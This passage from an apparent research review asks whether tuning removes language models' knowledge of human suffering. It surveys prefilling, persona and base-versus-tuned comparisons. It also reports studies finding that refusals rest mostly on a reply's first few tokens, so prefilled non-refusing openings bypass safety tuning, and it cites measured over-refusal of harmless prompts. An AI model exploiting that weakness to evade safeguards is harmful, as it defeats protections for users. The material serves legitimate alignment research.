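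*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, examined a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This team, too, compared the two models' next-word probabilities on text the tuned model had written. With one training recipe, the probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model was right 8.2% of the time and the tuned model 25.5%. The team then had the tuned model write its solutions again, but used the base model's choice of word wherever the two models' probabilities differed strongly. After about 29 substitutions per solution, roughly 5% of the tokens, accuracy fell below 8.3%. Most of the substituted words would have looked reasonable to a human reader.

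So a small share of changed tokens can account for the whole practical difference between two models. But the share may not always be small. When the team tuned the same base model on example solutions instead of by reinforcement learning, far more positions changed. These results come from mathematical training, and the proportions may differ in safety tuning.

Small changes also add up over a long text. Suppose a tuned model's loss on a real account is 0.05 nats per token higher than the base model's, too little to notice at any one position. Over 200 tokens the difference is 10 nats, and since e<sup>10</sup> is about 22,000, the tuned model assigns the whole account a probability about 22,000 times lower. A slightly lower probability for British spelling or for long sentences could produce the same figure, so the comparison has to subtract each model's loss on a matched neutral text first.

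Scoring both models on real accounts, which neither of them wrote, would remove the bias. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for first-person accounts of suffering. The closest studies are Kang and colleagues' work on human speakers and Kou and colleagues' on dialect. Kang and colleagues found that tuned models predict their own writing much better than people's, which is a good reason not to use the 92% figure as an estimate for testimony.

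It would help to look at where in the kettle account the loss rises. A rise at "I" and at the openings of sentences would suggest an effect of the assistant's manner. A rise at "four" or "Thursday" would be more worrying, because predicting those words takes some grasp of how people live with pain. I expect a mixture, and the test is meant to measure the proportions.

### Whether less variety means less content

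Tuned models give more uniform answers than base models, and the missing variety may have contained something of value. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, examined this with Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters. They drew five replies from each model to each of 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended ones, such as requests for advice. They measured uniformity by the share of distinct word stems that two replies to the same question have in common. This share rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model on the controversial questions, and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended ones.

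The chat model's replies were also much longer, about eleven times as long on the controversial questions. GPT-4 judged how helpful each base-model reply was and how much of it the chat model's reply covered. When a base-model reply contained something the chat model left out, it was usually a poor reply. On the controversial questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model much more often presented both sides. Lake and colleagues conclude that a tuned model largely keeps the base model's variety of views but puts them in one reply instead of spreading them over many, and that it drops the low-quality content.

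This account is plausible for opinions and advice. I doubt that it holds for testimony, partly because the study uses helpfulness to identify rubbish. A reply such as "It's hell, and after a while you stop telling people" offers no help, so a judge of helpfulness would probably give it a low score. Its absence from the chat model's replies would then count as quality control.

Combining several people's answers into one also loses more from accounts than from opinions. Five people's views on a yes-or-no question fit into a paragraph without much loss, but five accounts of back pain turn into "some people struggle at work, while others withdraw from friends", which covers the topics and leaves out details such as the piano stool. Lake and colleagues note that they used two English-language datasets and models of at most 7 billion parameters, and that GPT's judgments of similarity are imperfect.

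In their other experiment, they tested whether the tuned model can do anything that the base model can't. They gave the base model worked examples of the chat model's replies and a summary of the reply it was supposed to imitate. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five attempts shared 0.33 of its word stems with the chat model's reply, almost the same as the average of 0.34 between the chat model's own replies. This is further evidence that tuning adds little content, although the summary supplied some of that content. To find out whether tuning removes content, somebody would have to run the experiment in reverse and see whether a tuned model can be brought to write what its base model writes.

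### How much of tuning fits into the last layer

The comparisons so far look only at the models' outputs. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of tuning's effect could be reproduced by changing only the last step of the network. A language model's earlier layers turn the text into a long list of numbers, which a final matrix converts into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues left a base model's earlier layers unchanged and trained only an addition to the final matrix, to bring the output probabilities as close as possible to those of the tuned model. The resulting hybrid processes text exactly as the base model does and differs only in how it scores the next token. They call the parts of the tuned model's behaviour that the hybrid can reproduce "superficial".

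The results for Llama 2 show a clear difference between safety and other skills:

| Llama 2 | Base | Base with new last layer | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, 7 billion | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful replies, 13 billion | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 7 billion | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 13 billion | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| School mathematics, 7 billion | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
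| School mathematics, 13 billion | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

The new layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety and did equally well on a test of toxic language. Across both model sizes, it recovered 78% of the gain in truthful answers and 58% of the gain in mathematics. It was less successful on Mistral, where it recovered about a quarter of the gain in mathematics and gave harmful replies 12% of the time, compared with 6% for Mistral-Instruct.

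An arithmetic problem about a bakery shows what the layer missed. The hybrid laid out the solution in the chat model's orderly style and got all three intermediate sums right, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894, which is $200 too much. Chen and colleagues suggest that the missing part involves reasoning and combining information from different places in the text. If they are right, the gap could matter for testimony. Understanding why the woman with the kettle says "four" requires connecting the number with the fact that she managed to get to the surgery.

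The hybrid gave no more harmful replies than the chat model, yet its earlier layers still processed every sentence about pain or despair just as the base model did. A model can therefore be as cautious as the chat model without losing what the base model learned about suffering. The chat model itself may work differently, since its developers' training could change every layer. The test was also fairly narrow, because Chen and colleagues trained the new layer and tested the hybrid on questions from the same four collections, none of which is about suffering.

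Their method could be applied to testimony without much difficulty. A researcher would give the base model a new last layer, trained to imitate the tuned model on ordinary prose, then score the base model, this hybrid and the tuned model on the same accounts and neutral texts. Suppose that, after subtracting the difference on neutral texts, the tuned model's loss on the accounts is 0.10 nats per token above the base model's. If the hybrid's loss is 0.09 above, nearly all of the increase could come from the way the model selects words. If it is only 0.02 above, most of the increase depends on changes in the earlier layers. Those changes might have removed knowledge or only altered how the model gets from the same knowledge to an answer, and we can't determine which from output probabilities.

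## Having both models continue the same opening

Researchers can also give a base model and its tuned version the same opening and compare what each writes next. When the opening is the start of the assistant's reply, they call this prefilling. Prefilling suits base models, and it is also relevant to how safety tuning works, because much of the tuning's effect is on the first words of a reply, which the researcher supplies.

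### Shallow safety alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety tuning "shallow safety alignment" when it changes a model's output probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of a reply. They tested 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Gemma models on 330 harmful requests. The tuned Llama model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the tuned Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

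Qi and colleagues tested how far into a reply the tuning reached. They paired each request with an answer that complied and measured the KL divergence between the tuned and base models at every token of that answer. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Replies that begin without a refusal therefore often continue as the base model would.

They also tried the reverse, giving base models the opening of a refusal. Without that opening, the Llama and Gemma base models gave harmful replies to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests. When the reply already began "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, with no change to the models. They had learned in pretraining that a person who starts this way rarely goes on to help. Safety tuning can therefore prevent many harmful replies just by making such an opening likely.

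Qi and colleagues explain why training tends to stop there. People who write example replies have no reason to write one that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores replies that the model itself produces. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, what the model would write after a different opening hardly affects the score. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason. A reply that begins as a refusal nearly always continues as one, so the base model already gives the later words a fairly high probability. Small changes to the weights barely move probabilities that high, so almost all of the effective training signal comes from the tokens that start the refusal.

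This research is about refusing harmful requests, whereas someone who asks an assistant about back pain normally gets sympathy and advice. Tuning may still mainly change the start of that reply, since Lin and colleagues found the largest differences between base and tuned models at the start of replies to ordinary questions too. If so, a tuned model that is given its opening words might write about pain much as its base model does.

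### Training that reaches further

Two years later, researchers still consider shallow alignment typical of tuned models, but some newer methods spread the change over more of the text. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. When they compared each model before and after this training, under the same instructions, the two versions diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision and then less and less during the reply.

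Models can also learn to reason about safety at greater length. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reward a model for examining whether a request is harmful, answering consistently with that examination, and offering something useful when it refuses. Safety training can also have effects beyond the first few tokens without teaching this reasoning. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, report such effects from preference training alone, after sorting the pairs from easy to hard and training in three stages.

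Models that refuse equally well can also differ in how they arrive at a refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, taught three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse, using example replies, example replies with written reasoning, or preference pairs. In each model, they looked for the direction in the activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Plain examples and preference pairs produced directions that resembled each other more than either resembled the direction produced by examples with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the reasoning version's signal rose gradually through the network instead of peaking in the middle layers.

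The training method also affected how often the models refused harmless requests. Nguyen and colleagues used 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. Gemma refused 36.0% of them after training on plain examples and 0.8% after training on examples with reasoning. Messages about despair or painkiller overdoses can sound dangerous in the same way, so two models trained on much the same requests may differ in how guarded they are about them.

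A prefilling result for one model therefore doesn't show how tuned models behave in general. Models that reason before they reply are harder to test. Replacing the reasoning with the supplied opening makes the comparison with the base model simple, but it skips the stage where the training may have had most of its effect. Researchers should test such a model with and without its own reasoning before the opening.

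### Where Gemma's expressed distress comes from

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) contains the most detailed use of prefilling to study emotional language. It studies distress that models express as their own rather than what they know about human suffering, but its design is a good starting point for testing that knowledge.

Google's Gemma and Gemini models can produce replies full of self-reproach and despair when a user keeps rejecting their answers. In one test, a model received an unsolvable number puzzle and then seven rejections in a row. More than 70% of these conversations with the tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model reached at least 5 on a frustration scale from 0 to 10. The figure was below 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

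Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, was instructed to find and rate the most negative expression in each reply. A remark like "i give up" scored 3 or 4, and a complete breakdown scored 9 or 10. Repeated attempts at the puzzle did not count as frustration unless the wording was openly emotional. A second model re-scored 260 replies, and 78% of its scores were within one point of the first model's.

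To find out whether Gemma's distress came from pretraining or from tuning, Soligo and colleagues needed base models to take part, although base models are not trained to answer chat messages. They solved this with prefilling:

1. They took 20 highly frustrated replies by tuned Gemma, ten to number puzzles and ten to text questions such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*.
2. Claude marked where emotional language first appeared. They cut the puzzle replies at two points, 20 tokens in, where the tone was still neutral, and at the first emotional expression. They cut the text replies only at the emotional point, because an earlier cut led to very little emotion.
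3. Claude paraphrased the openings to reduce any advantage Gemma would have from continuing its own style.
4. Base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, six models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote 50 continuations of every opening. Claude scored only the continuations.

The base models were broadly similar. On the puzzles, none averaged above 1.5. On the text questions, average scores ran from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo, and the share of continuations scoring 5 or more was 5% for Qwen, 8% for Gemma and 14% for OLMo. Tuning raised expressed distress in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. From a neutral start, 6% of tuned Gemma's continuations expressed high frustration, compared with 2% for base Gemma and none for tuned Qwen or OLMo.

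The gap between 6% and 2% comes from a small number of continuations. Each model continued ten openings 50 times each, so the percentages represent about 30 and about 10 continuations out of 500. If most of these came from one or two openings, another set of ten might give a different gap. The paraphrasing was also incomplete, since it covered only the last reply and left Gemma's earlier turns unchanged, which may have suited tuned Gemma best. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because it recurs across the types of opening and agrees with the full conversations, where tuned Gemma shows distress far more often than tuned Qwen or OLMo.

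OLMo's base model had the highest rate of frustrated continuations on the text questions, but its tuned model was among the calmest. Anyone who saw only the tuned model would have guessed wrongly about what pretraining had left in it. Soligo and colleagues did not have checkpoints from between the stages of Gemma's training, so they could not tell which part of the tuning raised the distress.

### Whether the calmer Gemma was hiding something

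Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma to be calmer. They used 280 preference pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated reply to the same number puzzle. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests, some of which had nothing to do with puzzles. Training on 650 calm replies as plain examples had not reduced the distress.

The retrained model did as well as before in mathematics and science. It also kept its score on EmoBench, which tests how well a model understands emotions and applies that understanding. Gemma's own expressions of distress had nearly disappeared, so the result shows that a model can express far less distress without any measurable loss in understanding emotion. However, this kind of benchmark is much cruder than an account of living with pain.

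Training against distress might only have stopped the model from expressing it. An experiment by Soligo and colleagues counts against this. Training only the layers from 40 onwards had little effect, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training the whole network. If the training had only filtered the wording just before output, changing the late layers should have been enough. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that a new final layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety in Llama 2.

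The other experiment measured internal signs of emotion. Soligo and colleagues sorted about 1,200 emotional words into anger, fear, sadness and three other basic emotions. They converted the activations of middle layers into word scores, as the final layer normally does, and measured how far the scores for emotional words rose above their usual level. During a long frustrated conversation, the original model's anger scores averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first reply. When the retrained model processed the same conversation, neither its anger scores nor its sadness scores averaged more than 0.2.

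So the training seems to have reduced more than the expression of emotion. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the method relies on scores for emotional words, which partly reflect how ready the model is to use those words. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect when the only independent evidence is the tone of the text. They also warn that similar training could leave internal states intact in more capable models.

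However, the retrained model could still write in a distressed voice. When it was given most of an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or more, which is lower than the original tuned model's share and similar to the base model's. The training had made Gemma much less likely to start such a passage but had not removed its ability to continue one. A test of testimony also needs to measure these two things separately, since a model may rarely bring up pain but still describe it accurately once the subject comes up.

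### A version for accounts of pain

The text can be the kettle account, the invented letter by a woman who has back pain but never names it. It doesn't need to be paraphrased, because neither model wrote it, and a chatbot's paraphrase could replace the odd details that make such an account informative.

The researcher cuts the letter at different points and decides in advance what will count as new in a continuation:

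| Opening | Text the models receive | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "I know which chair I can sit in at each house." | Any sign that sitting hurts or that she has to plan around her body | More about chairs |
| Telling | Everything up to "gone off the cinema" | A good day that she pays for later; a reason for playing the pain down to a doctor | Avoiding bending; hiding things from her family |
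| Named | The telling opening, after "I have had a bad back for nine years." | The same as for the telling opening | The back pain itself; how long she has had it |

The neutral opening tests whether a model brings up pain unprompted. Few continuations will mention it, because the sentence would fit a shy or very tall person equally well. The telling opening gives an attentive reader enough to work out what is wrong, so it mainly tests recognition. The named opening removes the need for recognition. If a model adds accurate details after the named opening but not after the telling one, it has knowledge of back pain but doesn't connect it with the woman's behaviour.

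Both models continue the openings in the plain-text frame described earlier. The tuned model also continues them in its chat format, where each opening is the start of its reply to a request for a reader's letter. If its guarded manner depends mainly on how it begins a reply, its chat continuations should be about as specific as those in plain text, because the opening is already written. If they are still bland after five sentences of someone else's letter, the tuning has affected more than the opening words. All continuations should have the same maximum length, since a base model that finishes one letter may begin another.

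Fifty continuations per opening are too few to detect rare details reliably. A detail that a model produces 2% of the time will be missing from a batch of 50 more than a third of the time, and a researcher could mistake its absence for evidence that the model has lost it. With 500 continuations, it would almost never be missing. The models should also sample from their full range of words, because the usual practice of discarding unlikely words would hide the rare details the test is meant to detect. But thousands of continuations of the kettle account would still show only how the models handle that one letter, so forty accounts with 50 continuations each are better evidence than one account with 2,000.

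### Scoring against what people write

Scoring a continuation by its similarity to the rest of the real letter would penalize some that are just as true to life, because the letter could have gone on in many ways. The woman writes that she is worse until Thursday, but another woman might have written that she misses her daughter's swimming competitions because the benches have no backs.

For a better standard, researchers can ask perhaps thirty people with long-term back pain to continue the same opening, then count how often each detail appears. If nine of the thirty mention worse pain after a good day, a model that includes this detail in 30% of its continuations matches the human rate, and one that includes it every time is probably repeating a stock idea. Judges with the condition can then rate the human and model continuations together, as they would whole accounts.

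The results should include two figures, how often a continuation treats the writer as someone in pain, and how many of those continuations contain accurate new detail. An invented example shows why a single count is not enough:

| | Base model | Tuned model A | Tuned model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Treat the writer as in pain | 600 | 200 | 600 |
| Of these, contain accurate new detail | 240 (40%) | 80 (40%) | 80 (13%) |

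Both tuned models produce a third as many accurate continuations as the base model. Model A mentions pain less often but is just as accurate when it does, which suggests that its tendency to mention pain has changed. Model B identifies pain as often as the base model but gives less information about it, which suggests that its knowledge is weaker or that it stays vague even after the opening. Since model A may mention pain only in the letters where it is most obvious, the researcher should also compare both models' accuracy on the same letters.

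### Openings that give the answer away

The main mistake in using this method is to choose an opening that supplies what the test is meant to detect. In Qi and colleagues' work, for example, starting a base model's reply with a few words of apology led it to refuse and look as safe as a tuned model, but those refusals were not evidence that it had received safety tuning.

The problem also affects the emotional openings in the Gemma experiment. In one of them, the assistant is already "extremely annoyed with myself" before the model starts writing, so a continuation in the same tone may show only that the model keeps to the tone it was given. The neutral openings largely avoid this, so the 6% for tuned Gemma is better evidence of a tendency than scores from the emotional ones. A separate check by Soligo and colleagues indicates that earlier text can have a strong influence. In long puzzle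 conversations, about 80% of Gemma's replies were highly frustrated by the fifth turn. The share was about 14% when the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with a note saying they had been omitted.

The telling opening of the kettle account already shows the woman concealing her difficulty from her husband and children. A continuation in which she also conceals it from her sister may be moving, but it only extends that pattern, so the table excludes concealment from the score. The researcher has to fix such exclusions before seeing any continuations, because readers easily come to believe that a fluent text contains more than the opening did.

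Even so, some details can be guessed from the opening by common sense. To estimate how many, the researcher can ask people who have never had lasting back pain to continue the same letters. If 10% of them mention worse pain after a good day, only the part of a model's score for that detail above 10% should count. This control is imperfect because many of these people will have watched a parent or a colleague cope with a bad back. A language model trained on text without any accounts of living with back pain would be a stricter comparison, but it would be expensive to train.

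A cheaper control is a decoy letter that sounds similar but has a different cause:

> I know which chair I can sit in at each house. At my sister's it is the one in the corner, because then nobody can speak to me from behind. I let the children answer the telephone. My husband thinks I have gone off the cinema.

The writer of the decoy letter is losing her hearing. If a model continues her letter with a day of housework that leaves her unable to stand up straight, it is applying a general script for ill health. For each model, the researcher should therefore take the rate of such details after the kettle opening and subtract the rate after the decoy. Suppose the base model includes these details in 30% of continuations of the kettle letter and 5% of the decoy, while the tuned model includes them in 30% of both. A researcher who looked only at the kettle letter would conclude that tuning had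 changed nothing, even though the tuned model had stopped distinguishing between the two women.

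## Asking a tuned model to speak as a person who suffers

A persona prompt describes only the speaker, for example "answer as a woman who has had back pain for nine years", and leaves all the words to the model, whereas a supplied opening gives the model its first words. Researchers have used persona prompts to build simulated patients with depression for trainee therapists to practise with. These studies deal with human suffering more directly than most of the work on word probabilities and openings.

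### Why a role might bring knowledge back

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a plainer account, describes a chatbot user as talking to a character in an AI-generated story, even after post-training. If this is right, the other characters, including people in pain, may still be available, and a prompt that names one could lead the model to say things the Assistant does not.

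Kang and colleagues put a similar idea into a formula. They regard a base model as a mixture of speakers, whose moods, beliefs and goals it has to infer from the text so far:

*p*(reply | text) = Σ *p*(speaker | text) × *p*(reply | speaker, text)

The sum runs over all possible speakers. The first factor is the weight of each speaker, and the second is what that speaker would say. In an invented example, someone asks how the weekend was, and a researcher counts the replies that mention feeling worse after a good day:

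| Speaker | Chance of mentioning it | Weight in base model | Weight in tuned model | Weight in tuned model with a role prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with back pain | 30% | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Outsider writing about back pain | 5% | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Assistant | 1% | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| **Share of replies that mention it** | | **12.1%** | **1.5%** | **24.8%** |

Here tuning cuts the share from 12.1% to 1.5% without changing what any speaker would say, and the role prompt raises it above its original level. If tuning had instead lowered the chance for the person with back pain from 30% to 5%, no role prompt could bring the share above 5%. A prompt can also put most of the weight on the wrong speaker. If it gave 0.80 to the outsider and 0.15 to the person with back pain, the share would be 8.6%, which a researcher could mistake for a partial loss of knowledge.

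Marks and colleagues support their view with evidence from models' behaviour, how training generalises, and models' internal workings. Two results described earlier also fit this view. Lin and colleagues' untuned base model could already play a guarded assistant, and Soligo and colleagues' calmer Gemma could still continue a distressed passage.

But the view may be incomplete. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona accounts for. A LessWrong commenter on *the persona selection model* points to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which large-scale reinforcement learning distorts the existing persona instead of switching to another. Such training might also alter the other characters.

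A tuned model may also be unable to take on another role completely. Kang and colleagues argue that tuning weakens a model's ability to pick up a personality from context. They cite research that traces the loss of variety to an "assistant axis" in the activations, which persists even under a persona prompt. If so, some weight in the example would stay on the Assistant whatever the prompt. In *Circuit Vignette*, Kauvar begins to trace what happens inside a model when a persona overrides the Assistant, but he examines a single case and presents the work as preliminary.

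### Eeyore and the limits of prompting

Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025), in *Eeyore*, argue that models tuned to be safe and positive hit a ceiling when they play someone with depression, and that better prompts do not lift it. They therefore trained a model for the part. They built a dataset of 3,209 examples from public conversations about depression, including counselling transcripts, chats between crowdworkers and Reddit discussions, and used it in four steps:

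1. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, turned each conversation into a profile of the client, with the person's situation, the severity of each symptom and any distorted patterns of thinking. Ten experts tried an early version of the simulator and approved 80% of the items in the profile. The team then removed three items that the experts had found ambiguous or redundant, and added others such as counselling history and suicidal thoughts.
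2. Starting from the tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, they trained the model to produce the client's lines when given the profile and the supporter's lines.
3. They built preference pairs without human judges. One reply came from the correct profile and the other from a copy with 30% of the items changed, for example from a severe symptom to a mild one. Of 4,778 pairs, 1,933 passed their checks.
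4. Ten mental health professionals chatted with the model and chose, at each turn, which of two replies was more like a real depressed person with that profile. This gave 250 usable choices.

Fifteen counsellors and senior psychology students then talked to Eeyore and to two simulators built by prompting GPT-4o. One, Patient-Ψ, describes the patient using a scheme from cognitive behavioural therapy that links beliefs, thoughts, emotions and behaviour. The other, Roleplay-doh, turns experts' feedback into written principles, then checks each reply against them and revises it. The raters scored Eeyore higher on all five scales, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. Its advantage was largest in avoiding long, polished, AI-like replies and in expressing emotion subtly.

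An automatic interviewer, which asked the simulated patients about their symptoms and rated the answers from 1 to 5, found almost no difference between them. Eeyore scored 4.29 for symptom severity, Patient-Ψ 4.28 and Roleplay-doh 4.22. For overall depression severity, they scored 4.46, 4.31 and 4.35, respectively. Liu and colleagues conclude that automatic ratings miss what experts notice. The scores could also mean that the prompted patients had the right symptoms but talked about them in the wrong way.

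The experiment doesn't establish a limit on what prompting can do. Eeyore and its rivals ran on different models, and Liu and colleagues did not test the original Llama model with the same profiles and no further training. They also did not measure what each training step contributed. Even a clear advantage for Eeyore wouldn't show whether the original model lacked knowledge of depressed speech, because the training supplied thousands of examples of it. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) trained a simulator on authentic Reddit conversations, with separate sets of parameters for different kinds of help-seeker. It reports more varied behaviour than earlier simulators, but that variety may also have come from the new training.

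Prompting alone can also earn good ratings from clinicians. In *TalkDep*, Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts for 12 simulated patients with minimal to severe depression. Each prompt gave a target score on a standard depression questionnaire, a few main symptoms, a life history and a way of speaking. One language model wrote sample therapy sessions for each patient, and a second estimated the patient's score from them. The team kept only the sessions whose estimated score was within five points of the target and added them to the prompt. Two clinical psychologists from outside the project then interviewed all 12 simulated patients, and their ratings averaged 3.92 out of 5.

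The sample sessions came from a model, so they added no human testimony beyond what that model had already learned. The result is therefore better evidence of retained knowledge than Eeyore's, though the prompts supplied symptoms and a style of speech. The psychologists found the language more convincing than the person, with published scores averaging 4.42 for fluency and 3.58 for humanness. Wang and colleagues had no human patients for comparison, so it is hard to say how far 3.58 falls short of a real patient's score.

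### How prompted patients differ from human ones

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with human ones. The researchers ran seven tuned models in both Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh and had each of the 14 combinations play the patients from 1,398 of the conversations collected for Eeyore. Another language model acted as the counsellor. The human conversations were acted or crowdsourced, not recorded in therapy, so not all the "human patients" had depression.

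A language model tracked patients' progress by labelling each of their messages as a problem (stuck and distressed), a transition (starting to reflect), a change (a new understanding) or filler. More than 40% of the human patients were still at the problem stage throughout the first 16 turns, while the simulated patients left it by about the third. The simulated patients' mood also followed a uniform course, mostly negative at first and increasingly positive by the fourth turn. Among human patients, 30% to 50% of messages at any turn were neutral, and neither negative nor positive feeling dominated.

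Other measures describe how the patients wrote. Lexical diversity is the average number of words a patient writes before the share of distinct words falls to 72%, so repetitive writing scores lower.

| Measure | Human patients | Simulated patients, 14 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 15 to 28 |
| Lexical diversity, average | 66 | 58 to 118 |
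| Lexical diversity, standard deviation between patients | 24 | 7 to 10 |
| Depressive words per 1,000 tokens | 4.2 | 2.1 to 4.6 |
| Hesitations and fillers per 1,000 tokens | 11.0 | 0.03 to 11.5, and below 1 in half of the combinations |

The vocabulary of depression is clearly present, since several of the models used depressive words about as often as people did. The models differ more from people in length, hesitation and variation between patients. These are mostly matters of manner, which tuning affects strongly. The fast recovery is harder to classify. It may come from the Assistant's habit of ending hopefully, or the model may not have learned how long people stay stuck. The counsellor was also a language model, and may have steered the conversation towards solutions faster than a person would. Hoang and colleagues got consistent findings with a second counsellor, but that was a language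 model as well.

They converted each comparison into a similarity score from 0 to 100 and averaged the scores. Patient-Ψ with the tuned Llama 3.1 8B was most similar to the human patients, at 61.8, and Roleplay-doh with gpt-oss-120b was least similar, at 33.3. Larger models did not consistently score higher. The Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored lower than the one with 8 billion in Patient-Ψ (55.6 to 61.8) but higher in Roleplay-doh (55.7 to 52.1). The smaller gpt-oss model scored higher than the larger one in both.

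Hoang and colleagues conclude that the framework has a larger effect than the choice of model. Their scores show that the framework matters, but not clearly that it matters more. Patient-Ψ beat Roleplay-doh with six of the seven models and by about 8 points on average, while the best and worst models were 15 points apart in Patient-Ψ and 22 in Roleplay-doh. The 8-point difference is more useful for the question of hidden knowledge, because each model had the same weights in both frameworks. Changing the prompts and checking procedure was enough to bring the same model closer to human patients, so the model must still be able to produce some of what a weak simulation lacks.

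The ranking also casts doubt on the comparison in *Eeyore*, because part of Eeyore's advantage over GPT-4o might come from its starting model. Liu and colleagues started from the model that came closest to human patients in this ranking, and GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o's successor, scored 51.3 in the same framework.

Hoang and colleagues checked their ranking with 20 mental health professionals, who read pairs of simulated conversations and chose the more realistic one. The majority choice agreed with the ranking in 92% of cases. The professionals saw only the first three patient messages, and the test was fairly easy because the two simulators in each pair were at least four places apart in the ranking. They described the less realistic patients as too articulate and self-aware, and too quick to propose coping strategies.

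### Base models as simulated people

None of these depression studies includes a base model, so they can't show which of the faults come from tuning. Kang and colleagues compared base and tuned models, though on ordinary conversation rather than accounts of suffering. For 1,024 points in Reddit threads, each model wrote eight versions of a participant's next comment. The base models received the thread as plain text ending with the participant's username, while the tuned models received an instruction to simulate that user.

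Their main measure of closeness to human text is MAUVE. A separate program converts each comment into a list of numbers that represents its content. MAUVE then groups similar comments and compares how the human and model comments are spread across the groups. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two sets are statistically indistinguishable. A model scores lower if it writes things people rarely write or leaves out things they often write. A second measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many of the eight versions differ in meaning.

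| Model | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, tuned | Vendi, base | Vendi, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.97 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 0.97 | 0.90 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.96 | 0.41 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.97 | 0.77 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.96 | 0.75 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.96 | 0.78 | 6.3 | 3.3 |

Every base model's comments were more varied and closer to the human comments than those of its tuned version. The gap in closeness ranged from 0.07 for Mistral to 0.55 for the smaller Qwen2.5, so it would be too simple to say that tuned models imitate people badly. The prompts also differed, because the base models received the plain thread while the tuned models received an instruction to simulate a user. The tuned models might have done better with the plain thread.

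Base models sometimes drift off the subject or lose track of the speaker's goal. To correct this, Kang and colleagues paired a base model with a tuned one in a "tandem". The base model writes several candidates, and the tuned model picks one but can't edit it. On Reddit, tandems with a tuned Qwen3 as the selector scored 0.93 with Mistral's base model and 0.92 with Qwen3's, slightly below the base models alone. When the tuned Qwen3 also wrote the candidates, the score fell to 0.73. The human quality of the text therefore came from the base model, and the tuned model was better at recognising a suitable comment than at writing one. In task-oriented dialogues, such as restaurant bookings, the tandem matched the order in which people request and give information better than either kind of model alone.

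One of their examples suggests why simulated patients say so much. In a travel-planning task, a human, a base model and a tuned model each played a tourist with a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating. When the assistant in the dialogue opened by asking how the tourist was, all three said they were doing well, but the tuned model immediately went on to ask for places with outdoor seating. Across model families, tuned models expressed three to seven times as many of their listed wishes per message as people or base models did. A tuned model with a list of symptoms may likewise treat it as a list of points to cover. That would help explain why, in PSI-Bench's best combination, 92% of the simulated patient's messages contained a marker of depression, such as a hesitation or an absolute word like "always", compared with 34% of human messages.

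### Missing knowledge, a refused role or a stereotype

Suppose a tuned model is asked to speak as the woman who wrote the kettle account, and it replies, "Some mornings the pain greets me before the sun does. I have learned to listen to my body and celebrate small victories." The reply mentions pain and uses "I", but she would recognise nothing in it as her life.

The model may not have fully accepted the role and may still be speaking as the Assistant under another name. Partial refusal is harder to spot than open refusal, and shows up as comfort, advice or quick acceptance that the prompt didn't ask for. A researcher can test for it by asking the model, still playing the same woman, about a dull week at work. If she finds small victories there too, the optimism isn't specific to pain and probably comes from the Assistant's manner.

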